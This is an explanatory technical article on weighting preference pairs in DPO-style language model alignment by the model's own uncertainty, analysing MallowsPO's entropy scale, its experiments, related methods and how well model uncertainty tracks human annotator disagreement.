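# Using a model's own uncertainty to weight training examples in preference alignment

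## What a weight does to a preference pair

Preference alignment is a stage of language model training in which the model learns from comparisons between responses. Each training example is a preference pair, which consists of a prompt and two responses, one of which an annotator (a person or another language model) has marked as better. Training raises the probability of the preferred response relative to the rejected one. Public datasets contain tens or hundreds of thousands of these pairs, and the usual loss function weights them all equally.

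*SP^2DPO* (He, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) describes preference data as a mixture of objective failures (such as unsafe answers or false claims), subjective distinctions such as style, and label noise. A trainer can treat these differently by giving each pair its own weight, but datasets rarely label pairs by type. The model's own uncertainty is one possible substitute for those labels, and it takes little compute. Whether it is a good substitute depends on what the uncertainty measures and on what a weight does in the loss.

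### From comparisons to a loss

Most methods start from the Bradley-Terry model, which the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. It gives each response $y$ to a prompt $x$ a score $r(x,y)$, the reward, and turns the difference between two scores into a probability:

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \sigma(\Delta), \qquad \Delta=r(x,y_1)-r(x,y_2), \qquad \sigma(z)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

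The sign $\succ$ means "is preferred to", and $\sigma$ is the logistic function, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. Equal scores give a probability of 0.5, a lead of 1.1 gives 0.75, and a lead of 2.9 gives 0.95.

In the older procedure, reinforcement learning from human feedback, a trainer fits a separate reward model to the pairs and then trains the language model to earn high reward. A penalty of strength $\beta$ keeps it close to a reference model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, usually a frozen copy of the model as it stood before this stage. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, showed that the separate reward model is unnecessary. Under that penalty the best possible model has a known form: it gives each response a probability proportional to $\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$. Solving for the reward gives

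$$r(x,y)=\beta\log\frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}+\beta\log Z(x)$$

where $Z(x)$ is a sum over all possible responses, far too expensive to compute. But $Z(x)$ depends only on the prompt, and the Bradley-Terry model needs only the difference between two rewards, so the term cancels. What remains is the implicit reward margin:

$$m=\beta\left(\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_w \mid x)}{\pi_\theta(y_l \mid x)}-\log\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l \mid x)}\right)$$

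Here $y_w$ is the recorded winner, $y_l$ is the recorded loser, and $\pi_\theta(y \mid x)$ is the probability that the model in training, with parameters $\theta$, gives to the whole response $y$. The preference probability is $p=\sigma(m)$. The direct preference optimization (DPO) loss is $-\log p$, averaged over all pairs. *TLRS-DPO* (November 2026) describes DPO as the foundation of modern preference alignment methods.

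The margin is on a log scale, so a small margin can mean a large change in probability. Rafailov and colleagues use $\beta=0.1$ by default. At that value, a margin of 1.1 means that the ratio of the winner's probability to the loser's is about 60,000 times what it was under the reference model. A response's probability is a product over all its tokens (the word pieces that a model produces one at a time), so a shift of 5 or 6 percent at each of 200 tokens is enough to produce this change.

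### The weight that DPO already contains

Training follows the gradient of the loss, so the gradient is where a pair's influence shows. The derivative of $\log\sigma(m)$ with respect to $m$ is $1-\sigma(m)$, which is $1-p$. The chain rule then gives, for one pair:

$$\nabla_\theta L=-\beta\,(1-p)\,\big(\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y_w \mid x)-\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y_l \mid x)\big)$$

The expression in the large parentheses sets the direction of the change, raising the winner's probability and lowering the loser's. The factor $1-p$ scales the size of the change. It is 0.05 for a pair with $p=0.95$ and 0.95 for a pair with $p=0.05$, which is nineteen times as large. Although every pair counts equally in the DPO loss, this factor makes them count very unequally in the update.

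When Rafailov and colleagues trained without this factor, simply raising the winner's log probability and lowering the loser's, the model could degenerate; one sample summary consists almost entirely of the word "when". But a low $p$ only means that the model and the recorded label disagree. The model may have something to learn, or the label may be wrong, and the update is equally strong in both cases. Any weight a trainer adds is applied on top of this factor.

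*ReNCE* (2026) points out that the implicit reward of every response is zero when the trained model equals the reference model, as it does at the start of training. The two log ratios in the margin then cancel, so every pair has $p=0.5$. A trainer who wants to weight pairs by $p$ from the first step has to take it from another model, or from one that has already had some preference training.

### Causes of uncertainty, and ways to measure it

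A pair can be uncertain because it is contested, meaning that informed people sincerely disagree about it. Its label can also be noisy, meaning that it differs from what the annotator would say on reflection, for example because of a misclick. Or the pair can be hard, meaning that the model in training ranks it against its label or cannot rank it, whatever people think. These causes overlap. For example, a mislabelled pair is usually also hard, because a good model ranks it against the label.

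The available measures of uncertainty do not match its causes. Response entropy depends on the model's next-token probabilities. *Preference Tuning with Human Feedback on Language, Speech, and Vision Tasks* (Winata, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) expresses the probability of a response as the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each given the prompt and the tokens before it. At every position the model therefore has a distribution $q$ over possible next tokens, with entropy $-\sum q\log q$, and a trainer can average this entropy along the response. The average is high where many continuations are plausible, as in a letter of condolence, and low where one dominates, as in a date. It does not compare the two responses, but the method MallowsPO uses it to estimate how much people disagree.

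Confidence does concern the comparison. It is the distance of $p$ from one half, so both $p=0.95$ and $p=0.05$ count as confident.

Measuring disagreement among several trained models takes more computing. In *Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment* (2025), Banerjee, Saha and Gopalan trained ten reward models on the same preference data with identical settings. The ten models gave widely different scores to one correct answer about who created Superman. The spread of these scores measures uncertainty that a single model's output doesn't show. *RewardUQ* (2026) compared four methods of estimating this uncertainty, some using several models and some using approximations that need less computing. It found that no method was consistently best and that the starting model and its size mattered most.

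*Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (Hüllermeier and Waegeman, 2019) distinguishes aleatoric uncertainty, which comes from randomness in the outcome itself, from epistemic uncertainty, which comes from lack of knowledge. Its examples are a coin flip and the question of whether the Swahili word "kichwa" means head or tail. Someone who speaks no Swahili would give each answer a 50 percent probability in both cases, but could use a dictionary to resolve only the uncertainty about the word.

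A contested pair is like the coin, and a pair from a field the model knows poorly is like the Swahili word. Random slips also count as aleatoric, at least for a model that sees only the prompt and the responses. The boundary between aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty depends on what the data record. Hüllermeier and Waegeman show that two overlapping classes can become separable once the data include another feature. Similarly, some of the disagreement on a contested pair would become predictable if the dataset identified each annotator.

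A single probability does not show which kind of uncertainty produced it. Johnson, Tarlow and colleagues (2024), in *Experts Don't Cheat*, imagine a predictor that gives a coin a 50 percent chance of heads. It may have learned that the coin is fair, or it may be unable to tell apart two coins with opposite biases, in which case 50 percent is the correct average over the two but wrong for each. Both predictors are calibrated, meaning that half of the flips they give a 50 percent chance of heads come up heads. Entropy does not help, because it is calculated from the same probabilities. *Can we trust our models?* (2026) notes that entropy does not distinguish an inherently difficult case from insufficient training.

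Collecting more data of the same form does not help either. *Do you understand epistemic uncertainty?* (2025) shows that, without assumptions about how the data arose, a model trained on one label per input can estimate only the total uncertainty and not its two parts. Two independent labels per input make it possible to separate them. Suppose that a model gives $p=0.5$ to a group of pairs. Two annotators will agree half the time if annotators split evenly on each pair, but they will always agree if everyone prefers the same response and the model just cannot tell which one. Johnson and colleagues prove that a model trained to predict both labels together, if calibrated, can use the correlation between the labels to estimate how far its own predictions are from the true probabilities.

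Comparing several models is a weaker version of the same test. If ten models all give 0.5, the pair looks contested. If five give 0.95 and five give 0.05, the average is still 0.5, but the cause looks like missing knowledge. The test can fail when all the models lack the same knowledge. Johnson and colleagues built an example in which an ensemble was confidently wrong because none of its members could represent the true pattern. *Position* (2025) adds that when models share a strong bias, the usual estimate of aleatoric uncertainty is too high. For example, ten models that cannot process Swahili may well all give 0.5 on a Swahili pair, and a question with a definite answer will then be mistaken for a matter of taste.

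### Outside weight and inside scale

A trainer can use a measure of uncertainty to control a pair's influence in two ways. An outside weight $w$ multiplies the pair's whole loss, giving $-w\log\sigma(m)$, where $m$ is the margin. An inside scale $c$ multiplies the margin before the loss is computed, giving $-\log\sigma(cm)$. The gradient of the loss with respect to the margin has magnitude $w\,(1-\sigma(m))$ with the outside weight and $c\,(1-\sigma(cm))$ with the inside scale.

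| Change to the loss | Push at p = 0.05 | Push at p = 0.5 | Push at p = 0.95 |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 0.95 | 0.50 | 0.05 |
| w = 0.5 | 0.48 | 0.25 | 0.025 |
| c = 0.5 | 0.41 | 0.25 | 0.093 |
| w = 2 | 1.90 | 1.00 | 0.10 |
| c = 2 | 1.99 | 1.00 | 0.006 |

An outside weight and an inside scale have the same effect at $p=0.5$, where training starts, but their effects differ as $p$ moves away from 0.5. For a pair that the model already ranks with $p=0.95$, an inside scale of 0.5 nearly doubles the gradient instead of weakening it, and a scale of 2 cuts it by about 90%. *ξ-DPO* (2026) derives the same pattern for changes in $\beta$ in a related loss, where a larger $\beta$ makes the gradient fade faster for pairs with a positive margin and strengthens the update for pairs with a negative one.

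He and colleagues prove that no set of fixed outside weights can reproduce inside scales that differ from pair to pair, because each weight would have to equal the ratio of the two pushes, which changes with the margin. Their method uses inside scales. Other language models rate how large and how certain the difference between the two responses is, and the product of the two ratings sets a separate $\beta$ for each pair, between 0.03 and 0.3. Relative to the common default of 0.1, $c$ ranges from 0.3 to 3. On AlpacaEval 2.0, an automatic benchmark of response quality, this method achieved a higher length-controlled win rate than a well-tuned single $\beta$ for two of the four models they trained.

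The two devices also differ in where they lead. Imagine that a trainer could fit one pair alone, and that a share $v$ of annotators prefers the recorded winner. Fitting to all the votes gives the loss

$$-v\log\sigma(m)-(1-v)\log\sigma(-m)$$

whose derivative is $\sigma(m)-v$. The loss is lowest where $\sigma(m)=v$, that is, at the margin $\text{logit}(v)=\log\frac{v}{1-v}$. An outside weight turns the derivative into $w\,(\sigma(m)-v)$, which is zero at the same place. The pair travels faster or slower to the same margin. An inside scale turns it into $c\,(\sigma(cm)-v)$, which is zero at $\text{logit}(v)/c$.

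When $v=0.75$, the best margin is $\log 3$, about 1.1, with any outside weight. With an inside weight of $c=0.5$ it is about 2.2, and with $c=2$ it is about 0.55. Scaling down a doubtful pair from the inside therefore makes its initial updates smaller but its best margin larger. With $\beta=0.1$, the ratio of the winner's probability to the loser's would end up about 3.5 billion times its reference value for $c=0.5$, and 243 times for $c=2$.

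He and colleagues' explanation that a smaller $\beta$ gives softer updates and a tighter tie to the reference model fits a short run better than a long one. A smaller $\beta$ does soften updates near the start, but it also puts the best margin farther from the reference model, and their appendix notes that the reference model drops out as $\beta$ approaches zero.

Most datasets store only a winner, so $v=1$. The derivative is then $-(1-\sigma(m))$, which shrinks as the margin grows but never reaches zero, so there is no finite best margin. *Simultaneous Reward Distillation and Preference Learning* (2024) notes that in DPO, with deterministic preferences, the difference in implicit reward tends to infinity whatever the value of $\beta$. There is still no finite best margin if $w$ or $c$ changes, but there is one with a soft label, which replaces $v=1$ with a share such as 0.75. This share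 can come from sources other than votes. *Margin Matching Preference Optimization* (2024) computes its targets from differences in quality scores, so a clear win gets a target near 1 and a near tie gets one close to 0.5.

All pairs train the same parameters $\theta$, so when two pairs pull $\theta$ in opposite directions, outside weights can decide the outcome. For linear models, *Understanding the role of importance weighting for deep learning* (2021) finds that weights do not change the final solution when the model can fit every example, but do determine it on the part of the data that the model cannot fit. Large neural networks can often fit every example. *What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?* (2018) weighted classes in ratios of up to 256 to 1 and found a strong effect early in training that, for most ratios, later became indistinguishable from no weighting.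 L2 regularization, a penalty on large parameters, restored some of the effect. *Understand the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning on Dataset Shift* (2025) found the same fading, and the same exception under L2 regularization, on a standard set of small images. All of these experiments weighted classes in ordinary classification, not preference pairs. Preference training usually stops after a few passes through the data, probably while outside weights still matter, but their effect then depends on when training stops.

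### Five example pairs

Five invented pairs illustrate these distinctions. In each pair, $v$ is the share of annotators who prefer the recorded winner, and $p$ is the probability that a partly trained model assigns to that winner.

- **Pair A** is settled and familiar. The prompt asks for the capital of Australia, and "Canberra" beats "Sydney".
- **Pair B** is contested, though the model is sure. The prompt asks for a note of condolence, and a short note beats a longer, warmer one. Six annotators in ten prefer the short note.
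- **Pair C** is settled among people and unfamiliar to the model. The prompt asks for the Swahili word for "head", and "kichwa" beats "mkia", which means tail.
- **Pair D** is a recording slip. The prompt asks for 17 plus 25, and the dataset records "41" as better than "42".
- **Pair E** is a sincere minority view. The prompt asks whether to give up a job to care for a parent, and the recorded winner puts family duty first. Three annotators in ten agree.

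| Pair | v | p | Push under DPO (1 − p) | Push toward the vote share (v − p) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.0 | 0.95 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| B | 0.6 | 0.95 | 0.05 | −0.35 |
| C | 1.0 | 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| D | 0.1 | 0.05 | 0.95 | 0.05 |
| E | 0.3 | 0.05 | 0.95 | 0.25 |

The last column shows how hard each pair would push the model if training fitted the votes instead of the recorded winner. This makes no difference for A and C. DPO keeps raising B's margin, which is already far too high for a six-to-four split. D pushes as hard as any pair in the table, although its label is wrong.

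Confidence is the same for A, B, D and E, since 0.95 and 0.05 are equally far from one half, so a weight based only on confidence cannot distinguish them. A weight that uses $p$ itself can separate A and B from D and E, but not A from B.

A formula that takes only $p$ as its input also cannot separate D from E, because both have $p=0.05$ and so get the same weight. If the formula cuts the weight of pairs that contradict the model, it reduces the influence of both the arithmetic error in D and the view held by three in ten annotators in E. If it raises that weight, it amplifies both. The vote shares do differ, at 0.1 for D and 0.3 for E, but the difference may not show up in a small panel. Among ten annotators, a pair with a true share of 0.3 gets one vote or none about 15 percent of the time. A vote share also doesn't show whether the minority was careless or sincere, and finding out would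 require going back to ask the annotators.

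## Response entropy as an estimate of disagreement: MallowsPO

Vote shares are expensive because several annotators have to judge every pair. *MallowsPO* (Chen, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) introduced the idea of replacing them with the model's own entropy in preference training. Chen and colleagues observe that people agree more about "1 + 1 = ?" than about the best US city to live in. A language model's next-token predictions are also more spread out for some prompts than for others, and they take this spread as a sign of human disagreement. Their method turns it into an inside scale for the DPO loss.

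### The Mallows model

The theory comes from a model of rankings that the statistician Colin Mallows published in 1957. Suppose that many people rank the possible responses to a prompt. The model has a central ranking $\mu_0$, roughly the consensus, and the probability of any other ranking $\mu$ falls exponentially with its distance $d$ from the centre:

$$P(\mu)=\frac{\phi^{\,d(\mu,\mu_0)}}{Z}$$

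$Z$ makes the probabilities add up to 1. The dispersion index $\phi$ lies between 0 and 1. Almost everyone gives the central ranking when $\phi$ is near 0, and all rankings are equally likely when it is 1.

Mallows studied two distances between rankings. One adds up the squared differences in each item's position, and the other counts the pairs of items that appear in opposite order. With three responses and $\phi=0.5$, the central ranking has a probability of 65% under the squared distance and 38% under the count of reversals.

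The main version of MallowsPO uses the squared distance. If $\mu_0(y)$ is the position of response $y$ in the central ranking, counting from 1 for the best, the probability that a person prefers $y_1$ to $y_2$ is

$$P(y_1\succ y_2\mid x)=\sigma\big(-2\log\phi(x)\,[\mu_0(y_2)-\mu_0(y_1)]\big)$$

This is the Bradley-Terry formula with ranks instead of rewards and one extra factor for each prompt. With $\phi=0.5$ the factor is 1.39, and a response ranked one place higher wins 80% of comparisons. With $\phi=0.9$ the factor is 0.21, and it wins only 55%.

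Finding the central ranking is computationally hard. Chen and colleagues avoid the problem by making the negative rank, $-\mu_0(y)$, the reward. The DPO derivation then goes through as before, the difference in rank becomes the implicit reward margin $m$, and the loss for one pair is

$$L=-\log\sigma\big(-2\log\phi(x)\cdot m\big)$$

So $-2\log\phi(x)$ is an inside scale, $c(x)$, that is large where people agree and close to 0 where they are evenly split. Ordinary DPO uses a scale of 1 for every prompt, which corresponds to $\phi\approx0.61$. A second version of the method, based on the number of reversals, replaces $\sigma$ with a more complicated function that also contains $\phi(x)$.

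### The entropy proxy

Nobody knows $\phi(x)$ either, so Chen and colleagues estimate it from the model. They reason from two extremes. If people agree completely, the next-token distribution should put everything on one token, which gives an entropy of 0. If people are evenly split, it should be uniform, which gives the highest possible entropy. They then use entropy to place all other prompts between the extremes:

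1. Run a frozen model (the pretrained one, or the one fine-tuned on demonstrations) along both responses. Compute the entropy of the next-token distribution after each token, and average the totals for the two responses.
2. Divide by the maximum, $N\log k$, where $N$ is the length of the longer response in tokens and $k$ is the size of the vocabulary. The result, $h$, takes the place of $\phi(x)$.
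3. Take the negative logarithm, $-\log h$.
4. Multiply by a constant that makes the average over the dataset equal to 1, as in DPO.

For example, suppose a model has a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, so that $\log k$ is 10.8. A pair with an average entropy of 1 per token has $h=0.092$ and $-\log h=2.4$. A pair with an average entropy of 2 has $-\log h=1.7$. If the dataset average of $-\log h$ is 2.0, the two pairs' scales are 1.19 and 0.84. The logarithm keeps the scales fairly close together, since doubling the entropy always subtracts the same amount from $-\log h$. On IMDB, a dataset of film reviews, almost all the scales lie between 0.8 and 1.2. They vary more on Anthropic HH, a dataset of conversations with human preference labels.

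The last step must discard the absolute level of the estimate because $\phi=0.092$, taken literally, would mean that a response one place higher wins 99% of comparisons, which is hardly plausible for an ordinary chat prompt. Chen and colleagues describe the rescaled value as a dispersion relative to the whole dataset. A prompt's scale therefore depends on the other prompts in the dataset, and adding thousands of trivia questions would lower the scale of all the existing prompts.

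The proxy takes little compute because it uses only the model's output probabilities. It also differs between pairs from the first training step, unlike the preference probability $p$.

### Wording and preference

In Anthropic HH, "What is the capital of Kentucky?" gets a scale above 1 and "How do you get over a fear?" gets one below 1. This fits the theory, but good advice about fear can also be worded in many more ways than an answer naming a capital, and the formula uses only this variety of wording.

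The paper's appendix has examples where response entropy is a poor estimate of annotator disagreement. One prompt with a low scale asks for three bullet points on how to teach a child to set the dinner table, and another asks why cartoon characters tend to have four fingers. Both allow many wordings, but annotators might easily agree on the better of two answers, for instance if one of them ignores the request for three points. One prompt with a high scale is a user's message that ends a conversation with "Thank you for this information." The reply is predictable because it is a polite formula, so its predictability is weak evidence that annotators would agree on which of two replies is better.

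The opposite error is also possible. Take a prompt that asks whether voting should be compulsory and demands a one-word answer. Even if the model is evenly split between "yes" and "no", its entropy at that token is only $\log 2$, or 0.69. With the numbers used above, this gives a scale of about 1.4, so the method would treat a divisive question as a settled one. (As written, the formula starts after the first token of the response and so leaves out even this entropy.)

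The upper extreme is also doubtful. A model with a uniform distribution over 50,000 tokens produces gibberish, while a model that is undecided between two well-written answers has fairly low entropy at most tokens.

Differences in length further distort the estimate. The formula as written sums the entropies over each response's own tokens but divides by the length of the longer response. If one response has 40 tokens and the other 160, both with an average entropy of 2, the formula gives 1.25 instead of 2. Unless the code corrects for length, the scale in the example above rises from 0.84 to 1.08, so the pair gains weight when it should lose some.

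Chen and colleagues tested the proxy in a simulation. They drew rankings from a Mallows model with a known $\phi$, took the top item of each ranking as the winner and the bottom item as the loser, and computed the entropy of the winners and of the losers. The estimate closely followed the true dispersion. However, the simulation measured the entropy of the votes themselves and used no language model or text. It therefore did not test whether entropy over tokens follows disagreement over responses, which is the step that needs evidence.

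MallowsPO does not compare its proxy with human votes. It plots the proxy's values for IMDB and Anthropic HH and concludes that human preferences vary more in Anthropic HH, which assumes that the proxy works. Other researchers have since compared model uncertainty with real votes, and the next section covers their results.

### What a low scale does over a training run

Chen and colleagues say that high dispersion reduces the weight on a pair. Winata and colleagues, whose survey shares three authors with MallowsPO, add that this prevents overfitting. Both descriptions are right about the start of training, when every margin is 0 and the push on the margin is $c/2$, where $c$ is the prompt's scale. A high-dispersion prompt with $c = 0.7$ gets a push of 0.35, and a low-dispersion prompt with $c = 1.3$ gets 0.65.

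As with any inside scale, the order later reverses, and the contested pair has a larger gradient than the settled one once both margins pass about 1.3. If a trainer fits vote shares, the best margin is $\text{logit}(v)/c$, as derived in the previous section. For a six-to-four split, that margin is 0.41 under DPO and 0.58 with $c=0.7$. At $\beta=0.1$, these margins make the ratio of the winner's probability to the loser's about 58 times its reference value under DPO and about 330 times with $c=0.7$.

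Consistent with this, MallowsPO states in Proposition 4 that the method is equivalent to DPO with the reward multiplied by $1/c(x)$, or with the penalty for leaving the reference model multiplied by $c(x)$. A scale of 0.7 therefore makes the reward 43% larger or the penalty 30% weaker, so the model can move farther from the reference model on contested prompts.

This follows from the Mallows model, although it looks like the opposite of what the method is for. In that model, the vote share depends on dispersion because $\text{logit}(v)$ equals $c$ times the difference in rank. Dividing by $c$ therefore gives back the difference in rank. For example, a response ranked one place above another wins 80% of votes on a prompt with $\phi=0.5$ and 55% on a prompt with $\phi=0.9$. DPO fitted to these votes would end at margins of 1.39 and 0.21, while MallowsPO with the correct scales would end at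 a margin of 1 on both prompts.

In theory, MallowsPO treats a close vote as noisy evidence of the consensus and trains the model to follow that consensus as firmly as on any other prompt. This suits a trainer who wants to recover the central ranking, but not one who wants the model to be less committed where people disagree.

Actual training runs are harder to predict because no finite margin is optimal when the dataset records only one winner per pair. A contested pair can end up with less influence or more, depending on how far the margins have grown when training stops.

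### The experiments

Chen and colleagues first trained GPT-2-large to write positive film reviews from IMDB prefixes. The squared-distance version performed about as well as DPO, as expected when nearly all scales are close to 1. The reversal-count version reached the same accuracy while staying closer to the reference model. That version also did better than DPO in a simulation with five options and 16 comparisons, but the simulation had no prompts and used a fixed $\phi$ of 0.05, so it didn't test the entropy proxy.

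They then trained Pythia-2.8B, a small open model, on Anthropic HH. GPT-4 compared its responses with those of a DPO-trained model, judging each pair in both orders. The test prompts came from Anthropic HH and two datasets the model had not trained on: questions from Stack Exchange, and Stanford Human Preferences, which covers subjects from cooking to legal advice.

| Test prompts | β | Win rate against DPO, squared distance | Win rate against DPO, count of reversals |
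|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic HH | 0.1 | 57.67% | 53.33% |
| Anthropic HH | 0.5 | 50.67% | 54.33% |
| Stack Exchange | 0.1 | 54.36% | 55.78% |
| Stack Exchange | 0.5 | 55.03% | 61.07% |
| Stanford Human Preferences | 0.1 | 53.33% | 54.33% |
| Stanford Human Preferences | 0.5 | 56.00% | 56.67% |

All twelve win rates are above 50%, though the paper gives no standard deviations for them. The Anthropic HH rates are all multiples of a third of a percent, which suggests 150 or 300 test prompts. With 300 prompts, a win rate has a standard error of about 3 points, so most of the individual results are weak evidence, and their consistent direction is stronger evidence. The advantage grows on unfamiliar data, as Chen and colleagues write, but mainly for the reversal-count version, whose average rises from 53.8% to 57.0%. The squared-distance version's average rises only from 54.2% to 54.7%.

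The larger experiment used Llama-3-8B-Instruct. For each prompt in the UltraFeedback dataset, the model generated five answers, the reward model ArmoRM scored them, and the highest- and lowest-scoring answers became a preference pair. Chen and colleagues added their scale to DPO and to two variants: IPO, which uses a squared loss, and SimPO, which drops the reference model and divides log probabilities by response length. The table shows length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval 2, with standard deviations in parentheses.

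| Base method | Without the entropy scale | With the entropy scale | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 42.55% (0.79) | 43.10% (0.77) | 0.55 |
| IPO | 43.38% (0.84) | 44.73% (0.87) | 1.35 |
| SimPO | 50.04% (0.77) | 51.89% (0.81) | 1.85 |

The gain for DPO is smaller than either standard deviation. The gain for SimPO is about 1.7 times the standard deviation of the difference, if the two measurements are independent. Both use the same 805 questions, so comparing the results question by question might be more precise. For DPO, Chen and colleagues also repeated training with ten random seeds, and MallowsPO had the higher average and maximum. MallowsPO also scored higher in five of six combinations of $\beta$ and learning rate, with differences from −0.81 to +2.23 points. DPO's score ranged from 27.42% to 42.55% across these combinations, so tuning $\beta$ and the learning rate affected the score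 far more than the entropy scale did.

The labels in this experiment are a problem for the theory because a reward model chose every winner, so no annotators disagreed about any pair. If the entropy scale helps here, it probably does so for some reason other than matching the spread of human votes.

*RainbowPO* (Zhao, Winata and colleagues, 2024) later broke ten DPO variants into components, including the entropy scale, and added each to DPO separately, again with Llama-3-8B-Instruct and UltraFeedback prompts. Three of the researchers had also worked on MallowsPO. Alone, the scale lowered the length-controlled win rate by 0.74 points with GPT-4 as the judge and raised it by 2.28 points with Llama-3-70B as the judge. The average change over four measures was +0.16. The scale helped much more when added last to a full combination of components, raising the GPT-4 score from 48.52% to 51.66%,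 with standard deviations of about 0.8. This is the best evidence that the scale is useful, but Zhao and colleagues have no explanation for why some components work better together than apart.

None of the MallowsPO or RainbowPO experiments includes a control in which the scales are computed as usual and then shuffled among the prompts. The shuffled scales would vary just as much but would have no connection to the prompts' entropy. If the gain survived, it would come from variation in $\beta$ and not from finding the contested prompts. Chen and colleagues list as open questions why MallowsPO outperforms DPO, how the dispersion index contributes, how to set $\beta$, and how to estimate dispersion more accurately.

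### The ranked-choice extension

Tang and Feng (2025), in *Beyond Pairwise*, reuse the proxy in a setting where annotators choose the best few of several responses. They average the token entropies over all the responses in the set and keep the rest of the formula except the rescaling to a mean of 1. They cite the simulation in the MallowsPO paper as evidence that the proxy works.

The way they use it is different, though. Their version of the Mallows model has another distance, under which the better of two responses wins with probability $1/(1+\phi)$, however far apart the two are in the central ranking. For pairs, this leads to a loss that counts the pairs the model ranks wrongly, each multiplied by $-\log\phi(x)$. A count has no useful gradient, so Tang and Feng replace it with a smooth curve:

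$$L=-\log\phi(x)\cdot\sigma(-m)$$

The entropy term is now an outside weight, $w$. At every margin, a contested prompt gets a smaller push than a settled one, so the reversal seen with an inside scale does not occur. The push is $w\,p(1-p)$, which is largest at $p=0.5$ and small when the model is confident about a pair, whether or not its preference matches the label.

This loss eventually gives minority preferences less influence. For a vote share $v$, it becomes $w\,[v+(1-2v)\,\sigma(m)]$, which keeps falling as the margin $m$ grows whenever $v$ is above one half. A 51% majority therefore pushes the margin up without limit, just as a unanimous vote does, and the weight $w$ affects only how fast the margin grows.

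In the pairwise setting, Tang and Feng's loss raised Llama-3-8B-Instruct's raw win rate on AlpacaEval 2 from DPO's 40.24% to 48.71% but lowered its length-controlled rate from 41.24% to 39.33%, which suggests longer answers. A version trained on the best two of five responses reached 53.01% raw and 41.95% length-controlled. On Arena-Hard, a set of 500 technical prompts, that version scored 37.2% to DPO's 32.6% with GPT-4.1-mini as the judge, but 25.8% to DPO's 25.9% with GPT-5-mini. A reward model again supplied all the preferences. No experiment removes the entropy weight while keeping the new loss, so the results provide little evidence about how well entropy works as a proxy for disagreement.

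### The five pairs

The next table assigns each of the five example pairs an illustrative scale, within the range that seems typical for chat data. The arithmetic and geography questions get 1.3 because their answers can be worded in only a few ways, and the condolence note and the advice on family care get 0.7. The Swahili question gets 0.9 because the sentence around the missing word is predictable but the word is not. In the last column, these numbers serve as outside weights in Tang and Feng's loss.

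| Pair | v | p | Scale | Push under DPO | Push under MallowsPO | Push in the ranked-choice loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (Canberra) | 1.0 | 0.95 | 1.3 | 0.05 | 0.03 | 0.06 |
| B (condolence) | 0.6 | 0.95 | 0.7 | 0.05 | 0.08 | 0.03 |
| C (Swahili) | 1.0 | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.50 | 0.45 | 0.23 |
| D (wrong sum) | 0.1 | 0.05 | 1.3 | 0.95 | 1.27 | 0.06 |
| E (family duty) | 0.3 | 0.05 | 0.7 | 0.95 | 0.62 | 0.03 |

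The scales distinguish A from B, which confidence cannot do. But MallowsPO increases B's excessive margin faster than DPO does. B also pairs a short note with a longer one, so the length distortion could raise B's scale above 0.7.

C loses a little influence because the model lacks a word that every Swahili speaker knows. Here the proxy counts ignorance as disagreement.

D gets the strongest push, a third more than under DPO. Swapping the winner and the loser leaves the scale unchanged, so the proxy can't detect a wrong label. It also makes wrong labels more harmful on prompts with short factual answers, where the scale is highest. The ranked-choice loss reduces D's push to almost nothing, but only because the model is already confident that 42 is right, and E loses its push for the same reason.

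MallowsPO reduces E's influence on training by about a third. A pair with the same two responses and the opposite winner would also get a scale of 0.7, so the reduction here is not specific to the minority view. Early in training, family advice as a whole loses influence relative to sums and capitals.

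## Does model uncertainty track human disagreement?

The entropy scale in MallowsPO works as intended only if language models are uncertain about the same items that divide people. Checking this requires several human judgments of each item, but *Whose Gold?* (2026) notes that few preference datasets keep every annotator's label. Most of the evidence therefore comes from text classification, where annotators decide, for example, whether a comment is toxic. A classifier's uncertainty is over a few labels rather than the wording of a whole response, so these studies test the general idea behind the entropy scale but not its formula.

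### How researchers score the match

Researchers usually measure human disagreement on an item by taking the share of annotators who chose each label and computing a quantity that peaks at an even split, such as the entropy of the votes. They then compare this with the model's uncertainty about the same item. The Spearman correlation compares how the two measures rank the items, and is 1 if the rankings are identical and about 0 if they are unrelated. The AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) measures how well the model's uncertainty detects divisive items. It is the probability that a randomly chosen divisive item has a higher uncertainty score than a randomly chosen non-divisive one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

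Small panels limit how high these scores can go. Three annotators all agree a quarter of the time on an item that splits the population evenly, and they split 27% of the time on an item where nine people in ten agree. In a dataset with equal numbers of these two kinds of item, even a measure based on the true population shares would have an AUROC of only 0.74 for finding split votes. A score of 0.6 with three votes per item is therefore less bad than it looks, and comparing methods on the same data is safer than interpreting a score on its own.

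### The Civil Comments audit

The largest test comes from content moderation. Yadav (2026), in *Two Uncertainties Are Not One*, examined 142,658 comments from the Civil Comments dataset, which records the fraction of raters who called each comment toxic. Most comments are harmless, so Yadav combined a random sample of about 25,000 with a larger sample that had extra comments on which raters were split. The model is a commercial system that Yadav calls System One without naming the product. It answers yes-or-no questions with probabilities instead of text.

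For each comment, the model answered ten questions in one call. The main question was whether the comment was toxic. Six others covered kinds of toxicity that the dataset also labels: severe toxicity, obscenity, threats, insults, attacks on identity and sexual content. The remaining three covered sarcasm, coded language and whether the comment targeted a person.

Yadav derived two measures of uncertainty from the answers. The first, native confidence, uses only the main question. If the model gives a probability $t$ that the comment is toxic, its uncertainty is $1-|2t-1|$, which is 1 at $t=0.5$ and 0 at $t=0$ or $t=1$. The second, the spread over sub-questions, is the average entropy of the six answers about kinds of toxicity, and it is high when several of these answers are close to 0.5.

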